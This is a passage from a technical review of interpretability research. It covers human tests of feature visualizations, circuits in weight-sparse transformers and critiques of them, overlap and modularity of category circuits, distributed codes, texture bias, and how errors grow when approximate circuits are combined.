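Even the 80% probably overstates what people understood. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two-photograph task but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, because they could see the images that activate the unit least and rule out the photograph that resembled them. This shortcut helps more with some networks than with others, so it can change how they rank. In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its baseline with the mid-ranking references.

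Colin and colleagues therefore designed a test that participants could not pass by eliminating a wrong answer. Each participant saw a feature visualization and nine photographs, with heatmaps showing where the feature was active in the photographs. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, and others described the feature in words. The features were directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. After quality checks, 377 participants remained.

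| Model | Trained with | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

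The clicking scores are more encouraging than the results with covered photographs. With heatmaps and separated features, people can often tell where a feature will be active. But the four general-purpose models, the ones in wide use, all scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labels. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score. A researcher's sense of having understood a feature is therefore poor evidence that they have, and tracing circuits by hand relies on that sense a good deal.

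Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's interpretability is unrelated to its performance, but six models are too few to show this. With that sample, only a correlation beyond about 0.8 would be significant. All their correlations between interpretability and classification or segmentation accuracy are negative, and one reaches −0.77. They did find a strong link between interpretability and how tightly a model's features concentrate in one region of the image. In 2023, Zimmermann's group looked for a similar relationship among single units and found no reliable one, so the link may hold between models without helping anyone identify the interpretable features within a model.

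Better pictures can help too. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study of 174 people, again with partly covered photographs, in which participants made more correct predictions with a newer visualization method called MACO than with the method that Olah and colleagues used. The units in this study came from the output layer, where each one already has a known category.

All of these experiments test whether people understand a single unit or feature. None tests whether people who are shown a circuit can predict what would happen if a connection changed. But errors about individual units accumulate across a circuit. If a reader labels each filter correctly 90% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, all the labels in a diagram of ten filters will be correct only 35% of the time.

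### What a feature visualization leaves out

One explanation for the modest scores is that an optimised image may excite a unit through different activity in the earlier layers than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They chose units in the last layer because each stands for a known category. For every earlier layer, they measured how similar the activity was for two photographs of the same category, for photographs of different categories, and for a photograph and the image optimised for its category's unit. They then rescaled the results so that photographs of the same category scored 1 and photographs of different categories scored 0.

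For roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored about 0, meaning that the image optimised for a category was no more similar to photographs of that category than unrelated photographs were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may have unusual colours and textures, but argue that it should at least activate the same detectors for parts of objects.

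This matters for circuits because an optimised image may activate a unit through kernels that photographs hardly use. This may also explain why the visualization of AlexNet's *conv3:56* looked so much more elaborate than the unit's 13-kernel circuit. The check is less informative about filters near the input, since it examined only visualizations of output units, and tests with drawn curves independently support the curve detectors' visualizations.

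There is also a mathematical limit. A visualization shows where a unit's response is highest (or lowest), and a function can have the same highest and lowest points as another while differing almost everywhere else. Take two units that each read two inputs between 0 and 1:

$$f=0.9x_1+0.1x_2,\qquad g=0.1x_1+0.9x_2.$$

$f$ and $g$ each give their maximum of 1 when both inputs are 1 and their minimum of 0 when both are 0, so their visualizations are identical. But if only the first input is present, $f$ gives 0.9 and $g$ gives 0.1.

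Geirhos and colleagues prove this more generally. Suppose someone knows only a unit's most and least exciting images and its response to each. Guessing the midpoint of the two responses for every other image will be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method that uses only this information can guarantee a smaller error, or even reliably tell whether a response will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Weighted sums of two or more inputs, like $f$ and $g$, can't be reliably predicted either. Among the kinds of function the researchers considered, only constants and straight lines in a single variable can.

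These are statements about guarantees, so they don't prove that visualizations mislead in typical cases, and people in the experiments did learn something from the visualizations. They also assume that nothing else is known about the unit. Anyone who can read the weights in the example can distinguish $f$ from $g$, which is a good reason to study circuits instead of relying on pictures of units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always in combination with other methods. They and Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, also showed that someone who controls a model can alter it so that its visualizations and pruned circuits mislead.

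### Language models trained with few weights

If the circuits in ordinary networks are hard to read, researchers can instead train networks whose circuits are simple from the start. In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others.

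They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes (single neurons or channels) that still performed it when every other node was fixed at its average activity. On average, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges (non-zero weights) than those of an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. Deleting the circuits and keeping the rest of the model badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

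A person can check every step of the circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. The rule stays this short even when the average covers hundreds of tokens (the units of text a language model reads). However, the same number of open brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. In an invented example, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.02 among 100. The model should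 therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it does. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment causes the opposite error, as the researchers predicted. Both errors occur in the complete model, so they test the explanation much better than the circuit's own accuracy does.

The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Even in the bracket circuit, the six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. Harder tasks still involve nodes with several meanings.

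With the total number of parameters fixed, models with fewer non-zero weights predict code less well. Making the model larger improves the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation than an ordinary one of equal ability, partly because computer hardware handles scattered weights inefficiently. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to produce a leading model, but they hope that small sparse models contain patterns that also occur in large ordinary ones.

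### Do the small circuits match the models?

A later replication, on models trained on short English stories, partly reproduced the main finding. Sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two of three tasks, and the advantage was weaker on the third. But the replication also gave strong reasons to doubt that the circuits show what the models do.

The most striking test used a nonsense task, in which the replication changed the correct continuation of a sentence from "he" or "she" to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about ten nodes, so the search did distinguish the two tasks, but it could evidently create circuits that weren't already in the model.

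Another test used sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. In all the sentences used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that evidently relied on this shortcut. When both names had the same gender, these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near 0, while the full model, which does not rely on the shortcut, gave it an average probability of 0.81. Some nodes also changed their meaning after pruning. For example, one node detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

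Part of the trouble comes from layer normalization, a step in transformers that rescales activity to a standard size. Suppose the activity in the full model has a size of 10, of which 2 supports the right answer, a share of 0.2. If a circuit keeps only 0.5 of that support but reduces the total size to 1, the share rises to 0.5. The circuit then favours the right answer more strongly after rescaling, even though it has lost three quarters of the evidence. Preventing this rescaling made the circuits much larger. It improved their behaviour on new sentences in one model but worsened it in another, so rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

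The replication has its own weakness, because it replaced deleted nodes with zeros where the original used averages. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but averages might have given more faithful ones. Its criticism also applies to the search and not the training, so sparse models could still be easier to understand. One researcher replied that he had seen the same problem in related work. A search that can delete many nodes at once can find deletions whose effects cancel to give the desired answer. He proposed deleting random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, since a faithful circuit should still work after any of these deletions. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their test was imperfect and that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing. The criticism applies less to the bracket circuit than to the others, because the bracket circuit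 correctly predicted mistakes of the unpruned model.

### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set a single weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then test the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and again only where it doesn't.

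Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies leaves 0.002 of that increase, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves 0.009, those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, so the rule passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically, because it would be too vague to explain anything.

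In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights had a rule that held reliably on new text. In the cleanest comparison, between two models with the same design trained on the same stories, the rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. About 98% of this sparse model's weights are zero, so roughly 18,000 of every million weights remain unexplained, compared with 985,000 in the ordinary model.

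This is independent evidence that sparse training helps, because deletions can't cancel each other out when only one weight is removed. But about nine in ten of the surviving weights still had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and no person tested whether the rules were useful.

### What carries over to convolutional networks

Sparse training and pruning after training may have different effects. In Zhang's pruned vision transformers, class circuits had fewer weights but no fewer nodes. Zhang required the circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. Zhang also limited the amplification from layer normalization and compared circuits only when they matched their models equally well. Under these conditions, a circuit in the unpruned model contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,000, and circuits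 in the main pruned models contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. Without the limit on amplification, the pruned circuits would have looked smaller. Some of the sixteenfold difference in language models could have a similar cause, though nobody has shown that it does.

Zhang also summarises the nearest convolutional evidence, which is mostly discouraging. Earlier studies found that pruning image classifiers did not make their individual units easier to interpret. Pruning separated simpler networks into more distinct groups of neurons, but it did not do this for small convolutional networks. When researchers trained convolutional networks specifically to form such groups, the circuits for image categories became smaller, but the groups were no more specialised for particular categories. Hamblin and colleagues came closer to Gao's approach in one respect, because they applied a sparsity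 penalty while training AlexNet further.

Scattered zeros would simplify a convolutional network's circuit diagram only if very few weights remained, because a kernel still counts as a connection if even one of its weights is nonzero. A layer with 256 input channels, 256 filters and 3 by 3 kernels has 65,536 kernels and 589,824 weights. If one weight in a thousand remains, at most 590 kernels still count as connections, an average of just over two per filter. Removing whole kernels would simplify the diagram at much lower sparsity.

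The criticisms of the language-model circuits apply to some vision circuits more than others. The common version of AlexNet has no layer normalization, so its circuits can't gain confidence through it, but ConvNeXt does have it. Hamblin and colleagues ranked kernels by score and required the circuit to reproduce a filter's output, which leaves much less room for deletions whose effects cancel out than training a mask to perform a task. The student project that trained masks on AlexNet's polysemantic filters is more vulnerable to this problem.

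Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They trained the two models' activities to correspond at each layer through simple translators called bridges. When they changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second edit had a weaker effect. The same approach could in principle pair a sparse convolutional network with InceptionV1, whose curve detectors are a known circuit that the results could be checked against.

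## Do the circuits of single features add up to an account of the whole network?

Every filter in a network could have a small circuit without the network having any separate parts. Suppose that each filter's circuit is a random 10% of the same set of kernels. One circuit leaves 90% of the kernels unused, and a second leaves 90% of those, or 81%. After $n$ circuits, the share in use is

$$1-0.9^n,$$

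which is 65% for 10 filters and 99% for 44. By then about 94% of the kernels belong to at least two circuits. Each filter depends on a tenth of the kernels, but together the filters depend on nearly all of them, and anyone explaining the network would have to explain most kernels several times over.

A modular network would divide into groups of filters, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Sparse circuits don't guarantee that a network is modular, and a modular network may lack sparse circuits because a filter could depend on all the others in its group.

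Real circuits can share more connections than random ones would, so their union can be much smaller. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) measured this union in image classifiers in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*. For each image, they started from the unit for the predicted category and kept the smallest set of inputs that supplied at least half of its value. They did the same for each of those inputs, and so on back to the pixels. The merged paths of all the training images contained 20.5% of AlexNet's synapses, 17.2% of VGG-16's, 22.2% of ResNet-50's and 41.7% of Inception-v4's. A synapse here connects two particular positions, so one weight accounts for many synapses. If 1,000 random circuits of equal size covered only 20.5% of a network, each could contain no more than 0.023% of it. The categories evidently reuse many of the same connections.

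These figures probably understate what a full account would need. The method picks the largest positive contributions, so it leaves out inhibition, and it stops at half of each unit's value. The share of weights used is also higher than the share of synapses used, because a weight counts as used if it matters at even one position.

### The overlap that chance produces

Two circuits can share components by accident, so an overlap means little until we know what chance would give. If two random circuits each keep a share $p$ of the components, they have a share $p^2$ in common, and together they contain $2p-p^2$. The expected overlap is therefore about

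$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

If two subcircuits each keep a random 10% of the kernels, their expected overlap (intersection over union) is 0.053. If each keeps 50%, it is 0.33. The subcircuits of AlexNet's circle detector had an overlap below 0.1, but random ones would also be expected to if each kept less than 18% of the kernels.

The formula assumes that circuits keep the same share of every layer. Real circuits usually don't, so a fair comparison has to be made layer by layer. For example, suppose a network has two equally large layers, and two circuits each keep all of the first and a random 10% of the second. Each circuit keeps 55% of the network, so the formula gives an overlap of 0.38. But the circuits share all of the first layer and 1% of the second, so their actual overlap is 0.85.

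### Circuits for AlexNet's 1,000 categories

Andrade and Konkle extended the pruning method of Hamblin and colleagues from filters to the 1,000 units in AlexNet's output layer, one for each category. They scored each weight by activity times gradient, much as ActGrad does, and rescaled the scores in the fully connected layers to run from 0 to 1. Then they deleted the lowest-scoring weights, first in the fully connected layers and then in the convolutional ones, until accuracy fell below a chosen threshold.

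To measure accuracy, they replaced the network's score for that category with the circuit's output and left the other 999 scores unchanged. They then took the rate at which the network correctly predicted the category and subtracted the rate at which it predicted the category when the object was absent. They refitted the bias of the circuit's output at each circuit size.

Correcting for false alarms improves on tests that use only images of the target category, but how strict the correction is depends on the number of images the false alarms are divided by. Suppose a circuit recognises 15 of 20 crocodiles but also labels 100 of the 19,980 other images as crocodiles. Subtracting 100/19,980 from 15/20 lowers the score only from 0.75 to 0.745, although just 13% of the images the circuit labels as crocodiles show one.

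On new images, the circuits had an average corrected accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the intact network. Andrade and Konkle give this as 90.9% of the original accuracy, at an average "sparsity" of 45.3% with a standard deviation of 16.2%. Sparsity here almost certainly means the share of weights removed, because if the sweep had gone through increasing shares kept, accuracy would have risen instead of falling below the threshold. On that reading, the average circuit keeps 54.7% of the weights, which makes it much larger than the 13-kernel circuit for *conv3:56*.

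For circuits of that size, the overlap expected by chance is 0.38, or 0.29 if they kept 45.3%. Andrade and Konkle plot the overlaps of all pairs in a histogram and describe most pairs as highly similar, but don't give an average. An overlap of 0.5 would be only moderately above chance, and possibly below it if some layers lose far fewer weights than others. The high overlaps therefore show that most of these circuits are not separate modules, but they don't establish that categories share particular pathways.

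A related study by Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, found much smaller circuits. The median circuit needed 5.0% of AlexNet's connections to reach 85% of the intact network's score. With 13.3% of the connections, the median score peaked at 188% of the intact network's. The researchers suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of this interference. False alarms could also explain the peak. If the intact network scored about 52%, 188% of that would be about 98%, which a circuit could reach by assigning too many images to its category. The researchers mention no correction for this in their abstract.

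The overlaps in that study ranged from under 1% to over 99%. Two random circuits that each keep 5% of every layer would overlap by 2.6% on average, so some pairs shared less than random circuits would, and others were nearly identical.

The improved procedure from 2026 gives a clearer picture, because Andrade and colleagues report sharing by layer. Their circuits keep only 6% of AlexNet but are 2% more accurate than the whole network. Each circuit keeps about 93% of the weights in the first layer, so any two must share nearly everything there. In the sixth layer the circuits keep 5.2% of the links, so the average link belongs to 52 of the 1,000 circuits. If the links were selected at random, nearly every one would belong to about 52 circuits, but the median link belongs to only three. A few links must therefore be used for a great many categories. For example, if 90% of the links belonged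 to three circuits each, the other 10% would have to average 493.

Many links in the later layers also serve almost only animate or almost only inanimate categories. The categories seem to share links in the early layers and split into groups later, which is a much weaker form of modularity than 1,000 separate circuits.

Another measurement gives much more uniform overlaps. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) compared the paths that different categories take through a network, counting units instead of weights. In AlexNet, the average overlap between ten randomly chosen ImageNet categories was 36.2%, and no pair among all 1,000 exceeded 44%. The average was 37.6% in ResNet50 on ImageNet, and 61.2% in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories. Gan and colleagues conclude that the paths are distinctive. But random paths would overlap by 36% only if each contained 53% of the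 units, and the actual paths are probably much smaller. If so, they share far more units than they would by chance, even though they are distinct.

### Does the network divide into modules?

Researchers can also look for modules directly in the weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated each channel as a point and each kernel as a line between two points, with a strength equal to the sum of the kernel's absolute weights. They used an algorithm to split the points into 12 groups, then added up the share of each group's connection strength that leads out of the group. They repeated the measurement on 100 copies of the network in which they had shuffled which channels each kernel connects. Dividing their totals by 12 gives the average share per group.

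| Network | Strength leaving a group, trained | Strength leaving a group, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Every network was more modular than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, so training does organise the connections to some extent, but the differences range from about 0.3 to 5 percentage points. The low figures for ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 come almost entirely from their design, since their shuffled copies also have low figures. Connections run mostly between neighbouring layers, so the algorithm can get a low figure in a deep network by putting a few consecutive layers into each group, which makes the groups stages of processing rather than modules that work side by side.

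How a network is trained can matter more. Filan and colleagues also trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with both pruning and dropout, which switches off random units during training. In that network, 53% of the connection strength left a group, compared with 66% in its shuffled copies. Small convolutional networks that they trained on handwritten digits and then pruned were slightly less modular than their shuffled copies, with 87% of the strength leaving a group, compared with 84% in the copies.

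A network can have modular weights without having modular functions. When Zhang removed 70% of a vision transformer's weights, the remaining weights became more modular. The gap between the model and its shuffled copies doubled from 0.27 to 0.54 on the same kind of 12-group scale, and it reached 1.03 with 90% removed. Yet the circuits for different categories overlapped as much as before. In the unpruned model, 2.66% of the nodes belonged to at least 90 of the 100 category circuits, about 14 times what random circuits of the same sizes would share. The average circuit contains 15% of the nodes, so these shared nodes make up nearly a fifth of it.

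The remaining overlap is greater between circuits for related categories. Żukowska and colleagues found that the circuits for two breeds of corgi shared far more connections with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which resembled the circuits for rifles. If each category had a separate module, related categories would overlap as little as unrelated ones.

Learned masks test function more directly. In *Are Neural Nets Modular*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network's weights and learned a mask that selects the ones needed for part of its task. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they kept only the weights needed for nine of the ten categories. Accuracy on the tenth fell sharply, while accuracy on the others barely changed. After they removed the weights used only for aeroplanes, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which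 also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

So each category depends on some weights that the others don't need. This doesn't show that a compact aeroplane module exists, because the procedure removes every weight that the other nine categories don't need, and the damage could come from thousands of weights that each help a little with recognising aeroplanes.

Csordás and colleagues also trained a small fully connected network to add two separate pairs of numbers. When they removed the weights needed for one pair, accuracy on that pair fell from 100% to 20%, but accuracy on the other stayed at 94%. The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. If vision networks do this too, a description of one circuit won't cover the others that do the same job, and an account of the whole network will have to be longer. InceptionV1's ten curve circuits are easier to summarise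 because they follow one pattern.

In networks with parallel branches, some of the modularity is visible in the layout. In 2021, Voss and colleagues at OpenAI reported that all 30 of the curve-related filters in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer sit in the branch with 5 by 5 kernels, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 filters. If filters were assigned to branches at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 10²¹. However, this branch has the largest kernels, which suit curves, so the design may explain why the filters formed there. The original AlexNet is a clearer example because it was split between two graphics cards into halves with identical designs. In every training run, one half of the first layer learned mostly colour filters and the other half mostly colourless ones. Later work with sparse autoencoders makes the boundaries between branches less sharp, since some of the features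 learned in InceptionV1 draw on several branches.

### When most connections matter a little

The main alternative to the circuits view is a distributed code, in which nearly every connection contributes and no small set accounts for most of the computation. As Barez and colleagues recount, Hinton and colleagues discussed in 1986 how a concept can be distributed across many units. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues found that networks which generalise well rely less on single units, and that a unit's selectivity for a category poorly predicts how much the network's performance depends on it.

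One might expect the success of pruning to refute a distributed code, but it doesn't. Take a filter that adds up $n$ equally important inputs, and let every two inputs have a correlation of $\rho$. A random selection of $m$ inputs then has the following correlation with the full sum:

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{m\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}{n\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}}.$$

With independent inputs, 100 out of 1,000 give a correlation of 0.32. If the inputs have a correlation of just 0.1 with each other, the same 100 give 0.96. Photographs make many filters rise and fall together, so such correlations are plausible. A perfectly distributed filter could therefore pass the test that Hamblin and colleagues used, with a tenth of its inputs and with nothing special about that tenth. (The example needs weights of the same sign. Opposite signs cancel what the inputs have in common.)

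The two views do differ about what happens when someone picks a different tenth. On the distributed account, random circuits should work about as well as selected ones, and repeated searches should return circuits that overlap no more than expected by chance. The evidence so far goes against this. Zhang's selected circuits matched the vision transformer's decisions on about 90% of images, while random circuits of the same size matched them on at most 68%. Repeated searches by Żukowska and colleagues returned circuits with overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8, far above the roughly 0.05 expected by chance. However, both results concern whole categories in transformers, not single filters.

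A milder distributed account fits the evidence better. A few connections could dominate each filter, while the many small weights carry distinctions that matter only when many filters act together. If so, preserving a network's whole representation should require keeping far more of the network than preserving one filter does. Truong and Hasson (2024), in *Pruning sparse features for cognitive modeling*, tested something close to this. They removed the least active parts of a small network while trying to preserve the similarity between its representations of each pair of images. On CIFAR-10 they could compress the network only about threefold, even though they accepted an R² of 0.8 between the old and new similarities. A larger network trained on handwritten digits shrank 74-fold, so the limit depends heavily on how much spare capacity the network has.

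### When local textures are enough

Another challenge is that circuits, even if they are small, may not assemble parts into objects. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge built BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that process small patches of an image separately. A BagNet scores each patch for every category and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches are. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct category was among the five highest-scoring for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. Patches of 17 by 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet's accuracy. BagNets also made errors similar to those of ordinary networks such as VGG-16.

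In the same year, Geirhos and another group of colleagues published a test of whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. Shown a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people nearly always went by the shape. ResNet-50 did so in only about 22% of the cases where it chose either the shape or the texture. If texture decides most classifications, the arrangement of wheels and windows in a car circuit may have little to do with how the network recognises cars.

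The texture account predicts that scrambling an object's parts will hardly matter, and that evidence from separate patches will simply add up, without one patch changing the meaning of another. The circuits view, at least as Olah and colleagues present it, predicts that a car with its wheels above its windows will activate the car filter much less than a normal car.

InceptionV1 computes some features that a BagNet could not easily. A curve of the size its curve detectors respond to most strongly departs from a straight line by only about 2 pixels across a 33-pixel patch, so most of what makes it a curve lies outside the patch. The dog-head filters also respond differently depending on which side of the neck the head is on. These circuits show that InceptionV1 does some spatial assembly, even though the BagNets show that ImageNet rarely requires it. But a network can compute a feature and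 hardly use it, so neither result measures how much of InceptionV1's accuracy depends on spatial assembly.

Later work has weakened the claim that convolutional networks are texture detectors by nature. The 2019 study found that the same ResNet-50 preferred shape in about 81% of cases after training on images with randomised textures. In 2020, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith traced much of the texture bias to how researchers crop and alter the training images. In 2025, Burgert and colleagues argued that forcing networks to choose between two conflicting cues had misled the field. When they suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time, networks trained on ImageNet depended most on local shape. The early circuits in InceptionV1 compute local shapes of this kind, small arrangements of edges, so the finding supports that part of the circuits view. It doesn't show how often the network assembles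 those local shapes into whole objects.

If the texture account were right, the whole network would be easier to describe, because a list of texture detectors and a rule for adding up their outputs would cover most of it. A distributed code would make a readable account much harder to write.

### How errors grow when circuits are joined

Tests of a single circuit leave the rest of the network intact. An account of the whole network would have to use approximate circuits throughout, so each circuit would receive inputs that are already slightly wrong.

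If each step in a simple chain has a correlation of 0.99 with what it should compute, and each adds an independent error, the correlation after $n$ steps is $0.99^n$, or 0.95 after five steps and 0.82 after 20.

Subtraction, which hid the difference between wolves and huskies in an earlier example, is a greater danger than depth. Suppose two filters each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.98. If a later filter uses the difference between them, that difference has a variance of only 0.04. A circuit with a correlation of 0.99 can have an error variance of about 0.02, so the error variances of two such circuits add up to about 0.04. About half the variance of the approximate difference is therefore error, and its correlation with the true difference is about 0.70.

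Errors can shrink when circuits are combined. If a filter averages 25 inputs that carry the same signal, the variance of independent errors falls to a 25th. If two circuits omit the same weak kernels, their errors may cancel when a filter subtracts one circuit's output from the other's. Predicting the combined error therefore requires knowing how the circuits' errors are related, as well as how accurate each circuit is.

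The category circuits in AlexNet have a similar problem, because Andrade and Konkle substitute one score at a time. Suppose the correct category leads ten rivals by 1 point each, and every circuit adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The correct category would lose its lead on 2.3% of such images if only its own score came from a circuit, but on about 34% if all 11 scores did. The average of 90.9% for 1,000 separate substitutions is therefore weak evidence of how a network would perform if it ran on all 1,000 circuits at once.

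In language models, for example, researchers train transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation with sparse features, and then trace circuits between those features. When transcoders replace the layers throughout a model, its top prediction matches the original's on only about half of prompts, according to Barez and colleagues. To get around this, researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoders miss on a given prompt. These nodes make the combined model reproduce the original exactly, but nobody has interpreted what they supply. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that removing the error nodes from circuits built from sparse features severely disrupts the model.

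### Has anyone rebuilt a vision network from its circuits?

No one appears to have published a test in which they rebuilt a substantial part of a vision network from circuits they had described, ran it in place of the original and measured the accuracy lost. The handmade curve detectors come closest, but they reproduce only ten of the 480 filters in one layer.

Software engineers have reassembled networks from pruned pieces, though their aim was to reuse the pieces. *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) cuts ResNets into one module per category. Each module detects whether an image shows its category, and a vote combines the answers. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the reassembled networks lost between 0.1 and 6.7 percentage points of accuracy, with an average loss of 1.77.

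This shows that modules extracted separately can work together, so errors don't necessarily ruin the result. But the modules are large. Their average overlap with the original network was 0.63, so ten modules of that size hold about six times as many components as that network. Although the experiment tests whether a network can be divided, it doesn't test whether the parts explain the network, because no one has described what happens inside them.

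Good accuracy after reassembly also doesn't show that the pieces are faithful to the original network. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) picks the best module for each category from several trained networks. The combination can outperform any one of them, but it can't be an account of how any single network works, because its parts come from several.

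Work on vision transformers has come closer to replacing a whole network. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) replaces activity in CLIP with the output of transcoders, from a chosen layer to the last. When the researchers replaced only the activity at the summary token, the position used to compute the model's answer, accuracy on three datasets stayed nearly the same and sometimes rose slightly. When they replaced the activity for the image patches, where the model processes the picture itself, the effect depended strongly on which layers they replaced. The summary-token test left all the patch processing to the original model. The transcoders are also trained to copy the model's activity, so even if they copied it perfectly, someone would still have to work out what their features and connections do.
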